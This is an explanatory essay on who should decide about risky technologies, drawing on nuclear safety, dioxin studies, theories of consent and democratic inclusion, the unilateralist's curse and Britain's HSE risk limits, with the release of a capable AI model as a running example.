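# Who decides about risky technology: experts, courts, companies, governments and the public in AI and biotechnology

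## What has to be decided about a risky technology, and why can experts not decide all of it?

The governance of risky technology is how companies, governments, courts, experts and the public decide whether people may use a technology that could do serious harm, and on what terms. They have faced this decision with nuclear power, pesticides, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). In each case, specialists knew far more about the technology than anyone else, but much of the dispute was about matters outside their expertise.

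A company might want to release an AI model that writes software better than any earlier one, but is also better at finding the security flaws that criminals use to break into computers. Someone has to estimate how many flaws defenders will repair with the model's help, and how many break-ins will follow. Someone also has to decide how much extra danger to a hospital's computers, for example, is worth accepting in return for cheaper software, a judgement that some regulators express as a numerical limit. The company and its customers would profit, while the hospital's patients, who may never have heard of the model, would carry part of the risk. Someone must also decide whether the company may settle all this by itself, or whether a regulator, a parliament or somebody else has the right to stop the release.

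How likely a harm is, how much risk is acceptable, how the risks and benefits should be distributed, and who should decide are different kinds of question, and people who agree on one can disagree on another. Two engineers may give the same estimate of the chance of a break-in but disagree about the release because one cares more about the patients and the other about the programmers. Evidence helps with all four questions, but it is enough to answer only the question of likelihood, and often only part of that.

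### Questions of fact that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer them. He thought the common division of labour, in which scientists settle the facts and politicians choose the goals, was too simple.

His leading example is the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. (Roentgens and rems are units of radiation, roughly equal for X-rays; a millirem is a thousandth of a rem.) If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, should raise the mutation rate by half of one per cent (0.15 / 30 = 0.005). Detecting such a small increase directly would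 take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 per cent. Raising the dose thirtyfold, to imitate what a woman might receive over her childbearing years, would still require about 10 million mice at 95 per cent confidence. The number of mice needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many. Even if the experimenter found no increase, there could still be an effect too small to detect, so no finite experiment can prove a dose harmless.

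Very rare accidents raise a similar difficulty. Engineers can estimate the probability of a reactor disaster by tracing the sequences of component failures that might lead to one and combining the known failure rates. The result might be a figure such as one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures, partly because nobody can prove that the engineers have thought of every sequence. Checking the figure by observation would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

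Weinberg's category is loose. It includes experiments that cost too much, choices of value, such as which branch of science deserves money, and the behaviour of individual people, which he thought too variable for social scientists to predict with the precision of physics. A letter of reply in the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, called for a distinction between questions that science can never answer and those that it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters in practice because waiting for more research makes sense only for questions that science cannot answer yet.

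The number of trials needed is a smaller obstacle for the AI model than it was for the mice. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in ten million uses therefore takes some 30 million clean trials, and computers can run trials far more cheaply than laboratories can breed mice. But the trials have to resemble what people will do with the model, and nobody can predict every use that millions of people, a few of them hostile, will find for it. What one determined attacker will try is the kind of individual behaviour that Weinberg said could not be predicted.

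Experts do not always admit where their knowledge stops. Allan Mazur, in *Disputes Between Experts*, called disagreement among scientific witnesses a major source of confusion to policy makers and the public, and Weinberg complained that neither side in the radiation dispute would say that the question was unresolvable. Weinberg wanted scientists to say where their knowledge ended and to hand over the questions beyond that point. In his example of a planned supersonic airliner, scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. It was partly uncertain whether the aircraft's exhaust would damage the ozone layer, so he favoured a hearing on that question in which opposing sides cross-examine each other, similar to the "science court" that others proposed. He left the decision on whether to build the aircraft to politics.

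### Values inside the findings

Even where science can give an answer, someone must decide when the evidence is good enough. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one risks being wrong. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that how sure the scientist needs to be depends on how bad the mistake would be. People need more confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in those terms.

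One objection is that scientists can report the probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. That doesn't seem to follow, since a scientist can give an estimate and its margin of error without treating either as settled. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that Rudner's critics had a point, but concludes that scientists who advise policy makers must make value judgements for practical reasons.

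Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), has a better answer, because she looks at choices scientists make before anyone reports a probability. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and regulators came to rely heavily on it. Pathologists have since reread the slides of the female rats' livers twice, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave three different tumour counts, and the seven pathologists of 1990 had to take a majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, so dioxin looks safer than it is and regulators control it too loosely. One who calls every borderline growth a cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry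 pays for unnecessary controls. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this problem, because the livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

The study also did not settle whether a safe dose exists. With 50 female rats at each dose, it could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, so the lack of a significant effect at the lowest dose may reflect a true threshold or the experiment's limited sensitivity. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than the United States and other countries that assumed none. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

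Douglas limits the role of values to judging which error would be worse. Wanting a claim to be true is still no reason to believe it, and values make no difference when the chance of error is tiny.

Whoever tests the AI model faces the same problem as the pathologists when the model gives a would-be attacker advice that is half right. Counting such answers as harmless makes the model look safer, but counting them as dangerous may keep a useful product off the market. If the company grades the answers itself, outsiders need to know how it graded the doubtful ones, which they can't learn from a single pass mark.

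### Control comes early and knowledge late

Waiting for experience to resolve these doubts often fails, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. He observed that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The delay has political as well as technical causes. Firms invest in the technology and customers arrange their lives around it, which gives both reasons to resist change.

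The day before releasing an AI model, a company can still retrain it, restrict it or withhold it, but knows only what its own tests have shown. The company will know much more a year later, by which time other firms will have built products on the model. If the company has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the model.

Collingridge's remedy, as Genus and Stirling describe it, was to make decisions that people could correct later. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, building systems that tolerate error, and making experts less dogmatic. Releasing the model to a few hundred users, with the means to withdraw it, would follow this advice.

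*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against several decades of regulation and finds it real but far from universal. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as through chimney smoke, so regulators can foresee the damage without understanding every detail of the invention. Disasters in aviation and nuclear power can happen in complicated and poorly understood ways, but a small number of competent organisations run the equipment and have built many layers of protection into it. Control has been harder in three situations: when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, as with the chemicals that thin the ozone layer; when the harm depends on how people respond to an invention; and when one name covers a changing collection of techniques. The article places AI in the last group, which fits because the danger lies mostly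 in what strangers choose to do with a general-purpose tool.

### The case for expert authority

The record in aviation and nuclear power is also the best argument for trusting experts. According to the same article, fatal accidents in civil aviation have been falling for decades. The Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards and was projected to cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer, while air pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Anyone who judged danger by public alarm would have wrongly ranked the reactor disaster above the coal pollution. The article concedes that a few decades may be too short to prove that engineers have rare catastrophes under control.

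Other questions have factual answers that neither debate nor a vote can change. Weinberg pointed out that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the operators had taken further precautions. He worried that public hearings could force a decision on a reactor's emergency cooling before researchers had finished their experiments. Yet he also thought that public pressure had improved American reactors. Soviet engineers, who faced no such pressure, had built their pressurised water reactors without containment shells until shortly before he wrote.

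Experts have made serious mistakes when they treated a problem as theirs alone. Ari Ezra Waldman's *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (2026) describes a case in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl. On the advice of nuclear physicists, the British government announced a three-week ban on moving and slaughtering sheep, but it did not lift the last restrictions until 2012, 26 years later. The physicists had relied on tests showing that soil holds caesium in place. Those tests used alkaline clay, but the Cumbrian hills are acid peat, where caesium keeps circulating. Farmers who knew the land and the sheep warned that the plan would not work, and the government did not listen.

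Waldman concludes that technical expertise is necessary but not sufficient, and asks whether a computer science degree should give anyone priority in making AI policy. One failure shows that even judging how likely a harm is may take several kinds of knowledge, though it cannot show how often experts go wrong, because it was picked for being a failure. The AI company's engineers can measure how fast the model finds flaws, but they need the hospital's technicians to tell them how many months a repair takes.

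### What makes a decision legitimate

Some people will object to any decision about the model. A decision is legitimate when people have reason to accept it as rightfully made, even if they disagree with it. Political scientists studying the European Union have identified three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf's *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003) describes two of them. A decision has input legitimacy when it answers to what the governed want, because they took part in it or can vote out those who made it. It has output legitimacy when it solves their common problems effectively. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how well the process between input and output runs. Under this standard, the people in charge should be competent and answerable, outsiders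 should be able to see what they are doing, and those with an interest should be able to get a hearing.

In Schmidt's account, good results can partly make up for thin participation, and vice versa, though Scharpf denies that one can fully replace the other. Schmidt argues that a fair process cannot make up for a bad policy or a lack of participation, but a corrupt or biased process discredits both the results and the participation. If the AI company tests its model well and no harm follows, it can point to that result, even though the patients had no part in the choice. If it then turns out that the company hid a bad test, the good result will not save its reputation.

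Scharpf adds that the need for legitimacy rises with what people stand to lose. A company can release a better spelling checker without anyone's mandate, but it may need one to release a model that could help someone shut down a hospital. Experts can claim legitimacy mainly through results, and that claim is strong as long as people agree on what a good result would be. But people often disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

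### Who could decide

Eight kinds of decision-maker recur in disputes over risky technology. One is the citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and report.

| Decider | What it is good for | Possible part in the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Acting quickly, with the closest knowledge of the product | Test the model and hold it back if need be |
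| Expert body | Estimating likelihoods and marking where the evidence ends | Check the company's tests |
| Regulator | Applying rules to case after case, with technical staff | Permit, restrict or refuse the release |
| Legislature | Weighing one group's gains against another's losses, under the eye of voters | Set the acceptable risk and say who pays for harm |
| Court | Hearing both sides of a particular dispute and giving a reasoned ruling | Rule on the hospital's claim for damages |
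| Citizens' panel | Finding out what ordinary people think once they have heard the evidence | Advise on which risks are worth taking |
| Referendum | Getting a public verdict on a plain yes-or-no question | Approve or reject a general ban, hardly a single model |
| International body | Dealing with harm that crosses borders | Agree common rules for all countries' companies |

Someone also has to decide who makes each part of the decision. Scharpf observes that in constitutional democracies, elected politicians generally hold the power to make new policy, courts restrain them, and independent agencies make choices within the purposes set by legislation, which a later majority can change. Where no law assigns the decision about an AI model, the company makes it by default, and so decides how much risk the hospital's patients will bear.

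## Who is entitled to a say in a risk that others create?

The hospital's patients never agreed to the extra danger from the AI model. Consent usually makes a large moral difference. For example, a surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed to it, but wrongs a patient by operating after they have refused. But a rule that nobody may put other people at risk without their permission would not only let any patient stop the release, but also prohibit almost every other activity.

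### Consent

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a harm must be before people may impose that risk without violating anyone's rights. If no chance is small enough, the right not to be killed rules out every act that raises someone else's risk of death, however little. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that nobody could then drive a car in a town where other people live.

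One could instead set a limit, say one in a million, and allow any risk below it. Nozick thought this did not fit the idea of a right. Stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum size for harms that are certain, and it is hard to see where a minimum probability would come from. Hansson grants that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm, but agrees that the number would have to come from outside the theory. An arbitrary limit can still be useful, as a speed limit of 30 rather than 31 is, but a theory of rights does not determine who should choose it.

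Requiring everyone's actual agreement to a risk gives everyone a veto. One resident could forbid a neighbour's car, and the neighbour could forbid the resident's coal fire. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates".

Other philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares two versions of this idea. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi let them know the odds of holding each position. If a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each chooser has a 20 per cent chance of becoming one. He concluded that they would choose the society with the highest expected well-being. A technology that slightly enriches most people and ruins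 a few could pass Harsanyi's test and fail Rawls's. People in disputes over risk often disagree about how much weight to give the worst outcome, so the thought experiment cannot settle such disputes.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on whether we judge it before or after the harm occurs. Suppose a product will give a million people a small convenience and kill one of them at random. Beforehand, each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which many would accept. Afterwards, one person has died for a convenience that was not worth their life to them. Erman and Möller (2018) describe the dispute over when to judge a risk in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*. Judging by the outcome seems to forbid many useful activities, although the philosopher Sune Holm argues that it need not. Judging by the chances beforehand makes most everyday risks easy to justify, provided that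 nobody knows who the victims will be. The hospital does not meet that condition, because the patients in intensive care already know that a computer failure would hurt them first.

### A fair exchange of risks

Risk analysts usually avoid the question of consent by treating a risk as acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total expected harm, no matter who benefits and who is harmed. Hansson tests this method with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Sending the repairman would result in 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas in 10, so the method requires the manager to send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

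Nine extra deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and the example leaves out the obvious step of asking the repairman whether he will go. The Stanford entry has a better example, in which the alternative gives each of a hundred people a 1 per cent chance of dying. The expected deaths are then 0.9 and 1, so spreading the danger adds only 0.1.

Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and looks for the conditions that override it. A benefit to somebody else is not enough to override it, because then the right would protect nobody. It would be too strict to require that every risk bring a greater benefit to the person who bears it, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive. But the pedestrian may well gain from a practice in which everyone can drive, and the same reasoning covers exchanges of different risks. For example,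 two families might each live beside a factory whose product only the other family uses. Each bears a risk for the other's benefit, and both may gain overall.

Even a system that benefits everyone can be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So he adds a fairness condition, under which people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

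Hansson's rule, which he calls preliminary, is the most workable of these answers because it explains why people may drive without treating accident victims as mere numbers in a total. It also changes the question about the hospital to whether the exchange is fair to its patients. It may be fair if they share in the benefits of cheaper software and somebody compensates them for break-ins, but probably isn't if all the benefits go to customers in another country. People will disagree about what share is fair, and the rule does not say who should settle the disagreement.

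### Everyone affected, or everyone under the law?

One proposal is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Roman law and illustrates it with the novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to influence him.

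The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that the principle includes far more people than it first appears to. The company's decision affects the patients if it releases its model, but they carry on as before if it holds the model back. Whether they were entitled to vote would therefore depend on the result of the vote and on which options were on the ballot. To avoid this circularity, Goodin includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that this means everyone in the world would ideally vote on everything.

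Goodin thinks that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. But random votes cancel out only on average. If a million people vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides is typically around 1,000 votes, so a village of 300 people who all oppose a chemical plant would win only about 62 per cent of the time. People with nothing at stake may also vote on prejudice or party loyalty, and then their votes would not cancel out even on average. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that a principle that includes everybody is no use for drawing boundaries, which was its purpose.

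Being affected by a decision may not be enough to entitle someone to a say in it. Anna Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, recalls another of Nozick's examples, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Stilz concludes that some decisions belong to a person or a group despite their effects on others, within limits set by justice. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone affected by a decision should get a vote on it, but it does little to support the AI company, because a right to run one's own affairs does not normally include a right to endanger strangers.

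Under the rival view, the all-subjected principle, only people who must obey a law get a vote on it, because the state will force them to comply. This excludes people whom a law harms but does not bind. If one country licenses the model and the hospital is in another, the patients have no say. The principle does include some foreigners, however. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin notes that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, which makes those foreigners subject to their laws. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating subjection to a law as one way of being affected by it.

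Giving foreigners a vote may not protect them. Stilz supposes that factories in Peru pollute the air of Bolivia. In a joint vote, 30 million Peruvians who wanted to keep their jobs could outvote 10 million Bolivians, and the pollution would continue with democratic approval. Stilz thinks an international commission might protect the Bolivians better if it heard their case and let them appeal. *Defining the demos* similarly argues that a people may govern itself as it likes but should not be allowed to impose harms on outsiders. Both proposals replace a vote with a legal limit, which somebody still has to write and enforce.

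Another way to protect a minority is to give people influence in proportion to what they stand to lose. Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their stakes to get more votes. He defends equal votes by arguing that a parliament decides so many matters that everyone's stakes roughly balance out. This defence is weakest for a body that deals with a single matter, such as a water board, and it would be just as weak for a regulator of one dangerous technology.

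### People who do not exist yet

Future people will live with many of today's risks and cannot vote on them. Goodin considers appointing guardians for them, as courts do for young heirs. That may work for children, whose parents know and love them, but not for distant descendants. If a person and all their descendants had two children each, and a generation lasted 30 years, the tenth generation, 300 years from now, would include 1,024 descendants, and nobody can feel a parent's concern for that many strangers. (Goodin gives the figure as 256, which is the number in the eighth generation.) He therefore prefers laws that set out what the state owes future people, perhaps with a commissioner who can complain when the state breaks them. A later majority could repeal such laws, but Goodin maintains that doing so would be undemocratic.

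Hansson's fair exchange also works badly for future people, who may inherit the benefits of a technology but cannot put anyone alive today at risk in return. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that chooses a risky energy policy to raise its standard of living for a century. Several centuries later, the policy causes a release of radiation that kills thousands. Parfit pointed out that such a policy also changes who meets whom and which children are born. The victims would never have lived without it, so it is hard to say that it made them worse off. Rahul Kumar, whose argument Erman and Möller summarise, replies that the community wrongs its successors by risking their lives for a small gain, even if the disaster never happens.

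Goodin has a further reason to limit what the living may do. He thinks each generation must be free to make its own laws, so no electorate may bind a later one. If he is right, this should also count against technologies that nobody can withdraw. Unlike a law, which can be repealed, an altered gene may be permanent once it has spread through a wild species.

### Reasons for deciding democratically

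Even if everyone agreed on who belongs in the group, they could still ask why it should vote rather than leave the decision to its best-informed members. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that an equal say treats people as equals in a way they can all see. His reasons are that people disagree about what is good for them, and that anyone who decides for others is likely to be biased towards their own interests and way of life. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) discusses a milder view, that everyone needs enough of a say but not necessarily an equal one. That would allow experts to have more influence than other people, as long as nobody had too little.

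In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The patients are in a somewhat similar position if their safety depends only on the company's good intentions, however careful the company is. This is a strong argument for outside control but a weaker one for voting, since a court or regulator that the patients could turn to might free them from the company's discretion just as well.

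Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large and varied groups make better decisions. She draws partly on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 people, the figure rises to about 98 per cent. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority of 101 people will be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

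Landemore also relies on a proof by Lu Hong and Scott Page that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has objected that the result follows almost trivially from its assumptions. The sheep farmers of Cumbria show that outsiders can know things that experts have missed. But most people know nothing about how a reactor's safety rods fail, so giving more of them a vote would not help.

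### The case for rule by the competent

If good judgement justifies democracy, better judgement might justify rule by those who know best. Philosophers call this "epistocracy", a term Viehoff defines in *Authority and Expertise*. David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what governments should do, but argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that knowledge does not by itself give anyone a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows which operation a patient needs still may not perform it without consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. In his essay *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund tests a claim to rule by whether all reasonable citizens could accept it. He thinks they could not all accept rule by economists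 or college graduates, because some could reasonably doubt that such people govern better.

The economist Bryan Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best is a better reason for ruling than being in the majority, and that Estlund, in his test, comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities, too, give orders and need a justification.

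In an article that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan avoids the objection. He agrees that expertise is not enough to give one person power over another, but claims that incompetence is enough to take that power away. He argues that a defendant has a right not to be sent to prison by jurors who ignored the evidence, and that citizens have a similar right against ignorant voters. He would therefore prefer to exclude uninformed and irrational people from voting.

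Brennan's argument is harder to answer than the simple claim that experts should rule. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, agrees that Estlund has not ruled out every form of epistocracy. But somebody would have to write the test of competence, and people could reasonably dispute it for the reasons Estlund gives. It is also unclear what the test would cover. An examiner could test voters on how radiation causes cancer, but not on how much cancer they should accept in return for electricity, because that question has no correct answer.

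A legislature can still let a safety regulator make the final decision on whether a machine meets a standard. It chooses the regulator for its expertise, but the regulator's authority comes from the legislature.

### When anyone can act alone

Where no body has authority over a risk that several people could each create, the most optimistic of them in effect makes the decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many harmful acts even if everyone means well. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner, who thought a few could do little harm, did so and started a plague that ruined large areas of farmland.

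Suppose that five companies can each release a harmful model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases it. With ten companies, that chance rises to 65 per cent. In general, for *N* actors who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

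The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can block an act, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. In the table, each of five actors is also assumed to have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a beneficial act harmful.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may act | 41% | 0.001% |
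| One named actor decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the companies make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, they would all make the same mistake, and every figure in the table would be 10 per cent. Real companies share some methods and staff, so the true figure for five companies is probably between 10 and 41 per cent. The 41 per cent applies only to acts that really are harmful, and does not measure how common such acts are.

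The model also assumes that all the actors want what is best for everyone and that the act does equal harm whoever commits it. A company that stands to profit is more likely to talk itself into a release, which makes the problem worse. But a careful company may do less damage than a careless one with the same technology.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can share their evidence, although that may be dangerous if the evidence is something like a recipe for a weapon. They can also demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of four actors should do so only if it exceeds the typical error in the estimates. Or the actors can agree on how to decide as a group. Even letting an arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, would remove the bias, though a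 majority vote is better at correcting individual mistakes. National laws can settle who decides within a country, but if the harm crosses borders, the most permissive country may decide for everyone.

One objection to restraint is that many valuable acts were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, and most of the colleagues who could have done the same presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little defiance helped them. Neither side has counted the cases. The argument for restraint is in any case much stronger for releasing an organism that nobody can retrieve than for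 publishing an embarrassing document.

A vote also requires deciding who may vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting the vote to those able to act, who are often easy to identify, but they see three problems. Two of three capable actors might favour going ahead while almost all of the millions of people affected oppose it. The limit would also exclude anyone who could have developed the technology but thought it too dangerous to try. And a country that intends to go ahead regardless of the vote has a poor claim to vote on what the others may do.

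## How much risk is acceptable, and who has set the limit?

Whoever has authority over a risk must still decide how much of it to allow. To find a limit, regulators and researchers have looked at the risks people already tolerate, the risks people say they would accept, and the balance of costs and benefits. Many regulators then express the limit as a number.

### Ways of finding a limit

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr inferred how much risk is acceptable from the risks people already tolerate. He assumed that society had learned by trial and error to balance an activity's dangers against its benefits, so accident statistics would reveal the public's standards. He compared the death rates of activities such as flying, hunting and using electricity with estimates of what each was worth to people. People seemed to accept about 1,000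 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk.

Starr's assumption is doubtful because people can put up with a risk without consenting to it. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby, and smokers once had no idea how dangerous smoking was.

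For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly how much risk was acceptable. Their 76 subjects, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They thought most of the 30 were more dangerous than they should be, which counts against Starr's idea that society had already found the right balance. They would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, but held involuntary, unfamiliar or dreaded risks to a stricter standard. The group was too small to represent a country, and people answering a questionnaire can ask for more safety without giving anything up.

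Economists compare the cost of reducing a risk with the value of the reduction. Suppose a factory exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year, and a filter costing £500,000 a year would cut that to 1 in a million. The filter would prevent 0.09 deaths a year on average, at about £5.6 million per death prevented. A regulator who values preventing a death at £2 million would not require the filter, but one who uses £10 million would. Somebody has to choose that value. The totals also leave out who benefits and who is in danger, as Hansson objected.

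A formal standard fixes the limit in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers know what they have to achieve, and outsiders can check their work. But the number usually comes from one of the other methods. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff and colleagues, 1981) also points out that people choose between options, not between risks. A risk worth taking to prevent blackouts may not be worth taking if a safer power station costs only slightly more.

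### How Britain chose its numbers

Britain's best-known risk limits came out of a planning dispute over Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor that the state electricity company wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. The public inquiry lasted from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. Sir Frank Layfield, the planning lawyer who led it, backed the reactor in his report, which was 3,000 pages long according to The Scientist's *Panel Backs New British Reactor*.

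Layfield also found that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk as a basis for debate. According to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, the government presented the resulting HSE report, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), as a contribution to public discussion. HSE recalled that, until then, many experts had thought risk figures too difficult for most people, or feared that discussing them would only provoke objections.

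HSE distinguished between accepting a risk and tolerating it. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate one if they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. HSE revised the document in 1992, with these limits:

| Yearly chance of death | What the limit applies to | HSE's reason |
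|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face | About the most that such groups ordinarily accept, for example at the coal face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on any member of the public | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near new nuclear stations | An inquiry had proposed it, and new stations could achieve it |
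| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Similar to the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave |

If a risk falls between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, the operator must still make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), taking into account what further reductions would cost.

Most of these reasons follow Starr's method, since HSE looked at the risks workers and drivers already tolerated. It gave no calculation for making the public's limit ten times stricter than the workers'. The public had a small part in the process, with individuals and organisations commenting on the document after officials had written it. Michael Barnes, the barrister who led the next inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, proposed the stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations. HSE rejected his other proposal, an average of 1 in 5,000 for a plant's workers,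 because the average would depend on whether the company counted staff who did not work with radiation.

HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. Caution can also do harm. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* blamed delay and expense partly on a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. If reactors are so expensive that coal-fired power stations keep running, the smoke will kill some people.

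### From 50 deaths to 8 billion

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between a plant that kills people one at a time and one that might kill a thousand in a single accident. HSE therefore looked for a separate limit on large accidents, again by comparison. Safety improvements at the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had reduced the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods, required the chance of a tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year.

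In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the nuclear approach to other industries, which most respondents to the consultation welcomed. Under its criterion for large accidents, a risk is intolerable if the chance of killing 50 or more people at once is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

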